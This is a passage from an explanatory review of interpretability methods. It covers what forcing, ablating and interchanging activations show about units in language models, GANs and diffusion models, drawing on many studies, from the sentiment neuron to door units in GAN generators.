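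Other cases in the same study were less extreme. On the prompt where the original edit had switched the answer from 17 to 15, Huang and Liu also replaced the output of the one remaining head. Compared with clamping both MLP outputs, freeing only layer 34 added about 0.036 nat to that head's effect, freeing only layer 35 added 0.055, and freeing both added 0.119, of which 0.029 is interaction. The two separate contributions and the interaction have the same sign, so the MLPs reinforce each other, as in a weak AND gate.

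These are interactions between whole modules, not between neurons. Each clamp fixes an MLP block's entire output vector at one position, and that vector sums the contributions of thousands of neurons. Clamping layer 34 also changes what the attention and MLP in layer 35 receive. The effects are small, and Huang and Liu calculated the single-clamp values from stored activations rather than from new replies. They did not establish whether any two individual neurons in those layers reverse each other's effects this way.

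## When a forced change supports a causal claim

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that, unlike in a drug trial, a researcher can run a neural network on the same input with and without an intervention. In a drug trial, nobody can see how the same patient would have done without the drug, so researchers have to compare groups of patients and hope that the groups do not differ in some other way. When a researcher forces a unit's activation, everything the network computes before that unit is identical in the two runs. So if the readout changes by more than numerical noise, forcing the unit caused the change.

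This is a strong result, but it comes from a run in which someone set the unit's value. Researchers usually want to know what the unit does without intervention.

### Four claims about a unit

Suppose that forcing a certain neuron high makes a language model name state capitals. A researcher might draw any of four conclusions:

1. The neuron can produce the concept (sufficiency).
2. The concept needs the neuron, so that without it the model stops naming capitals (necessity).
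3. The neuron produced the concept on a particular input, such as a question about Texas that the model answered with "Austin".
4. The neuron carries that step of the computation, meaning that its activation passes on the information the model uses to get from a state to its capital.

| Claim | Does forcing show it? | Does ablation show it? | Do both together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit can produce the concept | Yes, on the inputs tested | No | Yes |
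| The concept needs the unit | No | Yes, on the inputs tested | Yes |
| The unit produced the concept on this input | No | Sometimes, if the concept disappears | Sometimes |
| The unit carries that step | No | No | No |

Whether forcing a unit is enough to produce an effect always depends on the state of the rest of the network. Yona and colleagues, for example, forced the activation of their Obama neuron at a placeholder that already meant "some entity".

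The third claim depends on the neuron's own activation on the Texas question. If the activation was 0 when the model answered "Austin", the neuron did not produce that answer by being active, regardless of what happens when someone forces it to 6. If the activation was high and ablating the neuron removes "Austin", the answer did depend on the neuron, but the neuron may still have been a background condition, as oxygen is for a fire.

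The fourth claim can fail even when a unit passes both tests. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 on every geography question and raise the logits of all fifty state capitals equally. Forcing this activation on other prompts would make the model name capitals, and ablating the neuron would make capitals less likely, but the neuron wouldn't help the model choose Austin over Boston. Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons may be a similar real case, since their activations barely varied between questions.

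### Redundant units and backup units

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same time, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's throw is a backup that would have broken it a moment later.

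Two small networks illustrate the result of each experiment in these cases. Let s be 1 when the input calls for the concept and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier OR network, the output is y = min(1, a + b). In the network with redundant units, a = s and b = s. In the network with a backup, a = s and b = ReLU(s − a), so b turns on only when s is 1 and a is off.

| Test | y with redundant units | y with a backup unit |
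|---|---|---|
| s = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 |
| s = 1, ablate a | 1 | 1 |
| s = 1, ablate b | 1 | 1 |
| s = 1, ablate a and hold b at its original value | 1 | 0 |
| s = 1, ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| s = 0, force a to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 0, force b to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating one unit at a time finds neither unit in either network. Forcing finds both units in both networks, which is one too many in the second, because the backup unit b was at 0 on the original input and contributed nothing. Only ablating a while holding b at 0 shows that a produced the output in the second network. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the main unit in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, as it did for the attention heads mentioned earlier, but if it compensates fully, single ablations miss both units.

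Backup heads show that preemption happens in language models. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar units usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

Mueller recommends ablating active units and injecting high activations into inactive ones, and counting a unit as a cause if either test works. Ablation alone is simpler, but Mueller argues that it could consistently miss certain kinds of causes, rather than just a few causes here and there, because some behaviours may be stored more redundantly than others. That is a good reason to run forcing experiments as well, although the search will then also pick up idle backups like b.

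A unit can also strongly affect a later unit that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output itself. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller found a similar case in Pythia-70M, a small language model with a learned feature that helps it continue numbered lists. An earlier study had measured effects only on the next token and found no features that influenced this one. Mueller used the feature's own activation as the readout and found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. If forcing a unit doesn't change the output, it is therefore worth trying a readout closer to the unit.

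### Direct, indirect and total effects

Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, splits an effect according to the route it takes. In the backup network with s = 1, ablating a has a direct effect of −1 on y, measured with b held fixed, and an indirect effect of +1, because b switches on. The total effect is therefore 0. A forcing experiment that lets the rest of the network run measures the total effect, which is the right one for predicting what an intervention will do. The direct effect better describes what the unit itself was contributing.

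Vig and colleagues apply the same idea to a change in the input, and ask how much of its effect passes through a given unit. Their units are single entries of a layer's vector at one word. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is about 13.1. Let y(word, z) be this ratio when the prompt contains the word and the unit has activation z. Then

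total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect comes from changing the word while holding the unit at its "nurse" value, so it covers every route that avoids this unit, including routes through any other unit. The indirect effect comes from keeping the word the same and setting the unit to its "man" value.

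On average across 2,873 prompts about professions, a tiny fraction of the units had as large an indirect effect as all of them together. Most of these units were in the word embedding and the first hidden layer, which is not very surprising, since replacing much of a word's embedding is almost the same as replacing the word.

Measuring the indirect effect tests two links, from the input to the unit and from the unit to the output, while forcing tests only the second. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.4 on "nurse" and 0.5 on "man". Forcing it to 6 might flip the pronoun, but the indirect effect depends only on the change from 0.4 to 0.5 and could be close to zero. In that case, the unit could change the pronoun when forced, but it wouldn't be why the two prompts get different pronouns.

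### Four assumptions

To get from a forced change to a claim about ordinary operation, a researcher has to assume four things.

1. The network can reach the forced value. The value should lie in the unit's natural range, and the rest of the network should be in a state that can occur together with it.
2. The readout measures the concept, and not something that merely tends to change along with it.
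3. The context resembles ordinary use. A neuron that promotes capitals in a recipe may do something else in a geography question.
4. The unit is the right variable. Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, so a single neuron may be only a fragment of whatever carries the concept.

A researcher can check the first three by choosing better values, readouts and prompts. The fourth is harder, because the data may not distinguish between two descriptions of the same unit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of its neurons controls whether the Spanish translation uses the masculine "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to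 men, in which case the model expresses the gender in the text. Forcing the neuron produces "el" either way. A researcher can tell which description is right only by testing the model on sentences about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men.

### Causal abstraction, and when less will do

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed, sets a much more demanding standard. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task and says which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The researcher then copies a part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, and checks whether the output matches the simple model's prediction.

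Suppose a network adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two. To test whether a certain unit holds S, a researcher can run the network on 4 + 5 + 6, save the unit's activation, and insert it into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the unit holds S, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds only the first number, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network does not use the unit, the answer should stay at 6. Forcing the unit to a high value might increase the answer in either of the first two cases, so it would not distinguish them. Concluding that the unit holds S requires the predictions to hold across many pairs of inputs.

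The fourth claim needs this kind of evidence, but it takes a lot of work to get. Mueller notes that a researcher must have a hypothesis before starting, and cannot tell from a poor score how the hypothesis is wrong.

Many uses do not require evidence that the model normally uses the forced unit for the behavior in question. Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding to practical aims such as predicting or controlling what a network does. Someone who wants a model to write more formally, for example, needs only an intervention that works on new prompts without doing much damage. But a safety team that monitors a unit to detect deception needs the unit to be active whenever the model deceives, and a forcing experiment provides no evidence of that.

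### Does a successful edit show where something is computed?

Two studies give good reasons to doubt a common inference, in which researchers change a promising location in a network and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of locating a fact in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The first is causal tracing. In their illustration, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the probability returns. The second is editing, in which an algorithm called ROME rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

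Across 652 facts, edits did not work best in the layers where tracing had the largest effect, as they should have if both methods found the place where the model keeps the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

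Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, and editing shows where a change can override it.

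In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) looked for the best possible edit at each location. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. They used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A standard edit, which adds a fixed direction to each head's output, made the model's answers more truthful when applied to these heads. The same edit often had no noticeable effect when applied to 16 random heads. On that evidence, truthfulness seemed to be located in the 16 heads picked by probing.

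They then trained the edits to favour true answers over false ones. Edits trained at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as edits trained across all the heads, but edits trained at random sets of 16 heads often did too. When they trained edits at one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly drawn heads matched the result of training across all the heads, and none of the 5 had scored well on the probes. If that sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model could each match that result alone.

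Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. This is convincing for their edits but applies less directly to forcing a neuron, which offers far less freedom. A trained edit can choose any direction in a head's 128-dimensional output and adjust its strength to the input, while forcing a neuron can only change how much of its fixed vector w it adds. Success under that restriction is therefore more informative than success with a trained edit to a head. Their lesson about controls still applies, so researchers who tune the forced value for their chosen neuron should tune it just as carefully for the random neurons they compare it with.

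### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object that many claims about single neurons are too vague to be proven wrong. They cite a text model with a "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Ablating it hardly affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. In their own experiments, they trained image networks to have fewer neurons that favour particular classes, and the networks performed about as well as before, or sometimes better. This shows that a network can perform well without such neurons, but a network that has them may still use them.

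Leavitt and Morcos also show how to improve a hypothesis in stages. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is untestable. A better hypothesis is that "ablating these neurons should lower accuracy." Their strong version is that ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective each neuron is, and they compare this with a rival hypothesis that directions spread over many neurons matter more. They say this design separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove activity, so the experiments test only necessity in the sense used here. Forcing activity can test sufficiency, and Leavitt and Morcos praise GAN Dissection for manipulating units and predicting which objects will appear in the picture.

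Lee and colleagues argue that causal claims about features still tend to fail in three ways: the intervention changes other behaviours too, it works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or several different features produce the same effect. A claim about a forced unit should rule these out in advance. For example, "Neuron 512 is a tree neuron" could become a claim that an experiment could easily refute: "forcing neuron 512 to its 99th percentile adds more tree pixels than forcing any of 100 random neurons to theirs, in at least 80% of outdoor scenes, and adds no other kind of object".

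Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, turn causal requirements into training targets. They attach a new output stage to an existing network and give it one slot, a short vector, for each named concept. Let M be the contents of all the slots, h(M) the output, h(0) the output with every slot empty, and h(j) the output with only slot j filled. Their three criteria are

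necessity: h(M with an absent concept switched on) − h(M) = 0

sufficiency: h(0) + Σ over present concepts j of [h(j) − h(0)] = the correct output

independence: h(M) − h(0) = Σ over all concepts j of [h(j) − h(0)]

Independence means that the concepts do not interact. "Necessity" has an unusual meaning here: absent concepts should have no effect. A researcher running a forcing experiment hopes for almost the opposite, for example that switching on a tree unit in a treeless scene will make trees appear.

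In one test, Rountree and colleagues used a flight controller with four concepts, such as "climb" and "dive", two of which are present at any time. They measured how much of the effect on the output came from the slots of the concepts that were present. The share was 94.5% with the criteria and 88.1% for the same design without them. In an earlier type of concept network it was 50.0%, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four slots, even though that network identified the concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy on the two pairs. A network can therefore represent a concept accurately in a slot and hardly use that slot for the output. These figures apply to slots trained for the purpose, in a design where the input can reach the output only through them, and neurons in an ordinary network may not behave the same way.

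### The same inference in a microprocessor and a mouse

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on a chip whose design engineers fully understand, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and interfered with each in turn while the chip started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, though they call these interventions lesions. The readout was whether the game drew its first frame. Forcing stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and one game for 186, and made no difference for the rest. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a mistake, because they implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game happens to need while starting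 up and another does not. The intervention was exact and the causal effects were real, but the readout was at the level of whole games, which is the wrong level at which to describe a transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that having the chip repeat a single mathematical operation would have made the results more meaningful.

In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) used light to trigger a single chosen neuron in the visual cortex of awake mice that were watching visual stimuli. They recorded its neighbours with calcium imaging, which shows activity as changes in fluorescence. Excitatory neurons raise the activity of the cells they connect to, but exciting one suppressed other neurons on average, so the direct and total effects had opposite signs. A simulation in *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks*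 suggests that this can happen because the excited neuron also drives inhibitory neurons, which then quiet other cells with similar preferences. The result may also depend on forcing only one neuron. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* points out that most connections in the cortex are weak, so driving ten neurons together could have a very different effect from driving one. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, researchers stimulated more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned neurons in 15 mice, and the surrounding network strengthened or suppressed the matching activity depending on the size of the group.

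## Forcing units in image generators

Image generators let researchers measure the effect of forcing a unit in much more detail than the microprocessor experiment did. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the same numbers give the same picture. A researcher can therefore force a unit, rerun the generator with the same numbers and compare the two pictures, using a segmentation model to count the pixels of tree, door or window in each.

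It also helps that a generator computes its units before the picture. A classifier unit that activates on trees is detecting them, but a generator unit that matches trees must either help draw them or merely correlate with whatever does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied both kinds of network in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. In a scene classifier, they removed four units that matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and accuracy at recognising ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the classifier relies on those units, but its output is only a single label, whereas in a generator the researcher can see what appears or disappears in the picture.

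### Matching units to objects

The best-known experiments of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which diffusion models have largely replaced, so they are now mostly of historical interest. A GAN's generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real photographs. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators trained on churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes, and treated each whole channel as a unit. The layer it used most, layer 4, has 512 channels, each with a map of 8 by 8 locations.

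They began by looking for units whose maps line up with an object. They enlarged a unit's map to the size of the picture, marked the area where the activation was above a threshold, and compared it with the area that the segmentation model labelled as, say, tree. The score is

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

where IoU stands for intersection over union. If the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the trees cover 120 and the two share 60, the score is 60/160, or about 0.38. The best table unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34, on tables of many shapes, colours and materials. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the last few layers mostly matched edges, colours and materials.

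A match is only a correlation, and a unit was rarely the only one to match a given object. In the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator 65 units matched sofas.

### Choosing which units to force

To test for causation, Bau and colleagues forced units off by setting them to zero and on by setting them to a constant, k. Each unit has its own k for each class of object. For doors, k is the unit's average activation at locations where the picture shows a door. Each forced value is therefore ordinary for its unit, but forcing many units at a location without a door may produce an unusual combination of values.

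They measured the average causal effect as the object's area in pixels with the units on, minus its area with them off, divided by its usual area so that rare and common objects are comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the picture, but cover 25% with the units on and 4% with them off. The effect is then (25 − 4)/10 = 2.1. This number combines a test of sufficiency with a test of necessity, so a set of units could score well by adding many trees even if turning them off removed few.

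The measure also works for a single unit, but Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one. They therefore looked for sets of 20. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try, so they gave every unit a weight m between 0 and 1 and forced it only part of the way:

off: a becomes (1 − m)·a

on: a becomes m·k + (1 − m)·a

For example, with a = 1, k = 5 and m = 0.5, the two forced values are 0.5 and 3. Each unit's weight starts in proportion to its overlap score. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to maximize the causal effect, with a penalty on their overall size. Bau and colleagues then kept the 20 units with the largest weights. Ablating tree units chosen this way removed more trees than ablating the units with the highest overlap scores, so the units that best match an object are not always the ones that do most to produce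 it.

Most of the paper's results are therefore about 20 units at a time and reveal little about any one of them. The 20 could combine like an AND, like an OR or by simple addition, and forcing all of them together would give the same kind of result in each case. But Bau and colleagues also ablated successively larger sets of tree units, and the trees shrank further as the sets grew. That fits addition better than a strict AND, in which the first ablation would have removed all the trees.

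### What ablation removed

Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms by ablating a different set of 20 units for each. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, however, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Some windows turned into similar-looking objects, such as paintings.

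Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Chairs are essential to a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but the fixed limit of 20 units could explain the difference more simply. If 60 units help draw chairs and only 10 help draw curtains, ablating 20 will remove curtains and leave chairs, whatever the scene requires. Both explanations could be true, because training on rooms full of chairs might well produce more chair units. Ablating larger sets would show how much of the difference comes from the limit.

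In a 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units that best matched trees in a church generator, and tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Where trees disappeared, the pictures showed the walls and windows that the trees had covered.

They also examined unit 314 in a kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows. Its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, on a sample where half the pictures did. But the generator also drew large windows when unit 314 was inactive, so other units can probably draw them.

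The clearest result with a random control concerns visual flaws. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking through the pictures that most strongly activated each unit in one generator, and picked out 20 units associated with distorted patches. Ablating them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it almost unchanged, at 43.17. Their summary of a later talk, *On the Units of GANs* (2019), instead gives 52.87 and 32.11, a similar improvement.

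### Doors on buildings, but not in the sky

In the most informative experiment, Bau and colleagues forced on 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator, setting them to their door values at a single location of the 8 by 8 grid. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, angle, material and style suited that building. This worked well on windows and brickwork. If there was already a door nearby, it sometimes became larger instead. In the sky or on a tree, the same values produced no door.

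The 2020 study repeated the test with a different forced value k, the activation that each unit exceeds at only 1% of locations. Insertions at every location in 10,000 pictures, 640,000 in total, gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of k.

To see where the doors were lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer. The change grew up to layer 12, and in the last layer they traced, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They describe this as later layers vetoing the door, but say they do not know how the suppression works. Later layers might actively cancel a door in the sky, or drawing a door might require other channels, such as those for walls, to be active at the same place. In the second case, nothing would be blocking the door, and "veto" would be too strong a word. Forcing door units and building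 units together in a patch of sky would help distinguish these explanations.

Either way, a single average effect describes these units badly. As in the AND network, the average depends on the inputs, so it shrinks if the pictures contain more sky. Units that added a few pixels of door everywhere, including the sky, could also have the same average, though that would be a very different finding.

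Bau and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They reported the effect of insertion separately for each kind of background, which revealed the pattern. While searching for door units, they tested insertion only at locations where setting all 512 units to their door values would produce a door. Otherwise, most of the search would have covered locations where no set of units could have any effect. Their final scores used locations drawn from the whole picture.

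### Single channels in StyleGAN2

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that a single unit could do much more. They studied StyleGAN2, a later GAN that computes one number for each channel, called a style parameter. This number controls how strongly the channel's activations vary across the picture. Changing it rescales the whole channel, so it is closer to multiplying activations than to setting them at one location.

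To count the channels that affect only one part of the picture, they calculated how sensitive every area of 1,000 generated pictures was to a small change in each channel's style parameter. They marked the most sensitive areas in each picture and checked which labelled region, such as hair or mouth, these overlapped most. A channel counted as locally active if the same region had the most overlap in most pictures, and at least twice as often as the next most frequent region.

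| Training pictures | Channels tested | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

These shares come from gradients, so they don't show what happens when someone forces a channel high. They also leave out the channels that only convert activations into colours. The face model has 3,040 of those, none local, and including them lowers its share to about 21%. The three models differ in resolution, and Wu and colleagues used one segmentation model for faces and another for cars and bedrooms. Some of the gap between faces and bedrooms may therefore come from the measurement.

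Wu and colleagues then changed individual channels and looked at the results. For each part of the face, between four and ten of the ten most local channels had an effect they judged meaningful. Some channels were very specific, with separate ones for whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring.

In a further test, they took 26 attributes, such as grey hair or smiling, and compared the style parameters of 1,000 faces that had each attribute with the average over all faces. They examined the 30 most unusual channels by hand. For 16 of the 26 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without obvious side effects. The other ten included "chubby", "high cheekbones" and "young". No single channel made a face younger, but separate channels controlled wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. The failure may therefore have more to do with "young" as a concept than with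 the network.

This is consistent with the finding that objects depend on many units. Adjusting the colour of hair already in the picture is easier than drawing a door where there was none. Also, Wu and colleagues looked for channels that could change an attribute, but did not test whether the attribute depends on them.

### Diffusion models

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it over several steps, running the same network at each step with the user's prompt as a guide. An experimenter who forces a unit's activation must therefore also choose the step or steps at which to do it.

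The result can depend on the steps during which a unit is forced. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied FLUX.1[schnell], a model that makes a picture in four steps. They used features learned by a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Suppressing a small group of "cat" features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures. Suppressing them during the last two never removed it, so an experiment limited to those steps would have missed the features' effect on whether a cat appears.

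The closest modern equivalent of door insertion also uses learned features. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model, and built a tool that lets a user paint a region of the picture and add one feature there at a chosen strength. In their examples, single features produce recognisable changes. Some diffusion models run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference. In these models, adding a feature to both runs made its effects partly cancel, so Surkov and colleagues added it to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

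In their measurements, however, they changed sets of units rather than single ones. They generated pictures from two similar prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, and copied the activations of the units most distinctive of one animal into the run for the other. For the same amount of change to the picture, learned features brought it closer to the new prompt than raw neurons did in every kind of edit but one of the nine, deleting objects. This suggests that learned features are more convenient than neurons for editing pictures in this model, but it doesn't show what any one neuron does.

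Mazur and colleagues compared changing one feature with changing several. Image models tend to draw stop signs and ladybirds in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. On eight such prompts, the unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36.2% of pictures, according to a rater who did not know which pictures came from which condition. Multiplying the activation of a single "red" feature by −80 raised this to 56.2%, and doing the same to three related features as well raised it to 82.1%. Changing all four features also ruined the object in 13.8% of pictures, while changing only one never did. Multiplying by −80 pushes the picture hard away from red, whereas removing a feature's normal contribution would mean multiplying by 0, so the experiment doesn't show how much that contribution matters.

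Another of their experiments resembles a logical AND, because turning a dog into a cat seems to take two changes at once. One feature is active on the word "dog" and appears to hold back cat features. Reversing it on prompts for a dog produced no cats in 36 pictures. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced only one cat. Making both changes turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. Mazur and colleagues point out that the combined test used weaker settings than the separate ones, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, a survey that forced one feature at a time would have missed almost all of this effect.

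Most experiments on the raw neurons of diffusion models switch them off. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that zeroing just neuron 25 in the first layer that reads the prompt stopped Stable Diffusion from producing near-exact copies of several training images of people, and made its pictures more varied. *Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that neurons found this way store the memorised images. Many different inputs could still trigger the same image, and different methods for locating the responsible weights chose inconsistent sets. Zeroing neuron 25 may therefore block only the usual way of producing those images.

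Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a contrast similar to the one between curtains and chairs. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), zeroing 23 neurons removed Van Gogh's style from the model's output, but zeroing 14 "dog" neurons did not stop it from drawing dogs. Some claims about single neurons also depend on what is called a neuron. In *A Single Neuron Works* (2025), He, Weng and colleagues block harmful pictures by manipulating a "neuron" that is a learned feature of the encoded prompt, found by a sparse autoencoder, and not a neuron of the image model itself.

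Researchers also disagree about what channels with activations far larger than the rest do. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) zeroed small sets of these channels in five diffusion models. Picture quality and agreement with the prompt both fell sharply, while zeroing equally many weak channels had little effect. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that disrupting such channels damages fine detail but hardly changes what the picture shows. Turri and colleagues zeroed the channels in every layer and at every step, and a ruined picture will match its prompt poorly whatever the channels normally do. Their better evidence is that copying the channels' activations from one prompt's run into another's moved the picture towards the first prompt while keeping much of the second.

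### What the segmentation model misses

Pixel counts can mislead even when the segmentation model labels everything correctly. When ablating tree units uncovers a wall, the number of building pixels rises, but this doesn't mean that tree units suppress buildings. A count would also stay about the same if an object moved, and Surkov and colleagues found that an object they tried to delete sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture.

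The labels are often inaccurate. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 had an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects when tested against human labels. It is less accurate on distorted pictures. For an older bedroom generator, the segmentation model labeled sky, ground and buildings, and most of these labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues excluded the units associated with unrealistic pictures.

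Classifiers have similar problems. Wu and colleagues noticed that a lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, presumably because few men in its training photographs wore any. They therefore relied on changes in a classifier's score rather than on its final classification. As a baseline for noise, they also measured how much the scores changed when they altered only a picture's random fine texture.

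The hardest concepts to detect are those the segmentation model has no label for. For *GAN Dissection*, several people described what each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation model gave a confident label to 154 of these units but not to the other 47. Other people rated nearly all of the 154 labels as accurate. One of the 47 unlabelled units activates on the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, as in a widescreen film. Forcing that unit high would presumably add bars, but the segmentation model has no class for them, so the counts would show at most a small loss of whatever the bars covered. Also measuring the change in pixel values would reveal that the pictures had changed, and a person could then look at those that changed most.

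## Forcing single neurons in language models

After forcing a neuron in a language model, a researcher can read the model's output, which is slow and subjective, or check the probabilities of a few chosen tokens. Text has no measure equivalent to counting pixels in an image.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read one byte (roughly one character) at a time, predicted the next, and carried a state of 4,096 units from each step to the next. The reviews had no sentiment labels. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment from the network's units, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared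 with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

To test whether the unit also affects what the network writes, the researchers fixed it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. The reviews were mostly favourable ("Best hammock ever!") when the unit was fixed at 1, and were complaints about blank packages and broken products when it was fixed at −1.

Radford and colleagues printed a few random samples for each value and did not count how often the forcing worked. They also didn't show any reviews written without forcing. The training data contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so the network would probably have written favourable reviews anyway, which makes the complaints better evidence. Even the complaints sometimes included praise, and one began by calling the product a "great little item". The researchers did not force any other unit for comparison.

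Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned whether this one neuron held most of what the network had learned about sentiment. They trained classifiers on different sets of units and measured the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
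|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.7 percentage points. Most of 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons performed better than the sentiment neuron on the Treebank.

A hundred neurons have an obvious advantage over one, and 88.5% is still remarkable for a single neuron's activation. The two papers are compatible if the network represents sentiment redundantly, with one unusually clear copy in this neuron and the rest spread over many others. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the network itself unchanged, so their result doesn't show whether the generated reviews would lose their tone without it. Ablating the neuron while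 the network generates reviews would test that.

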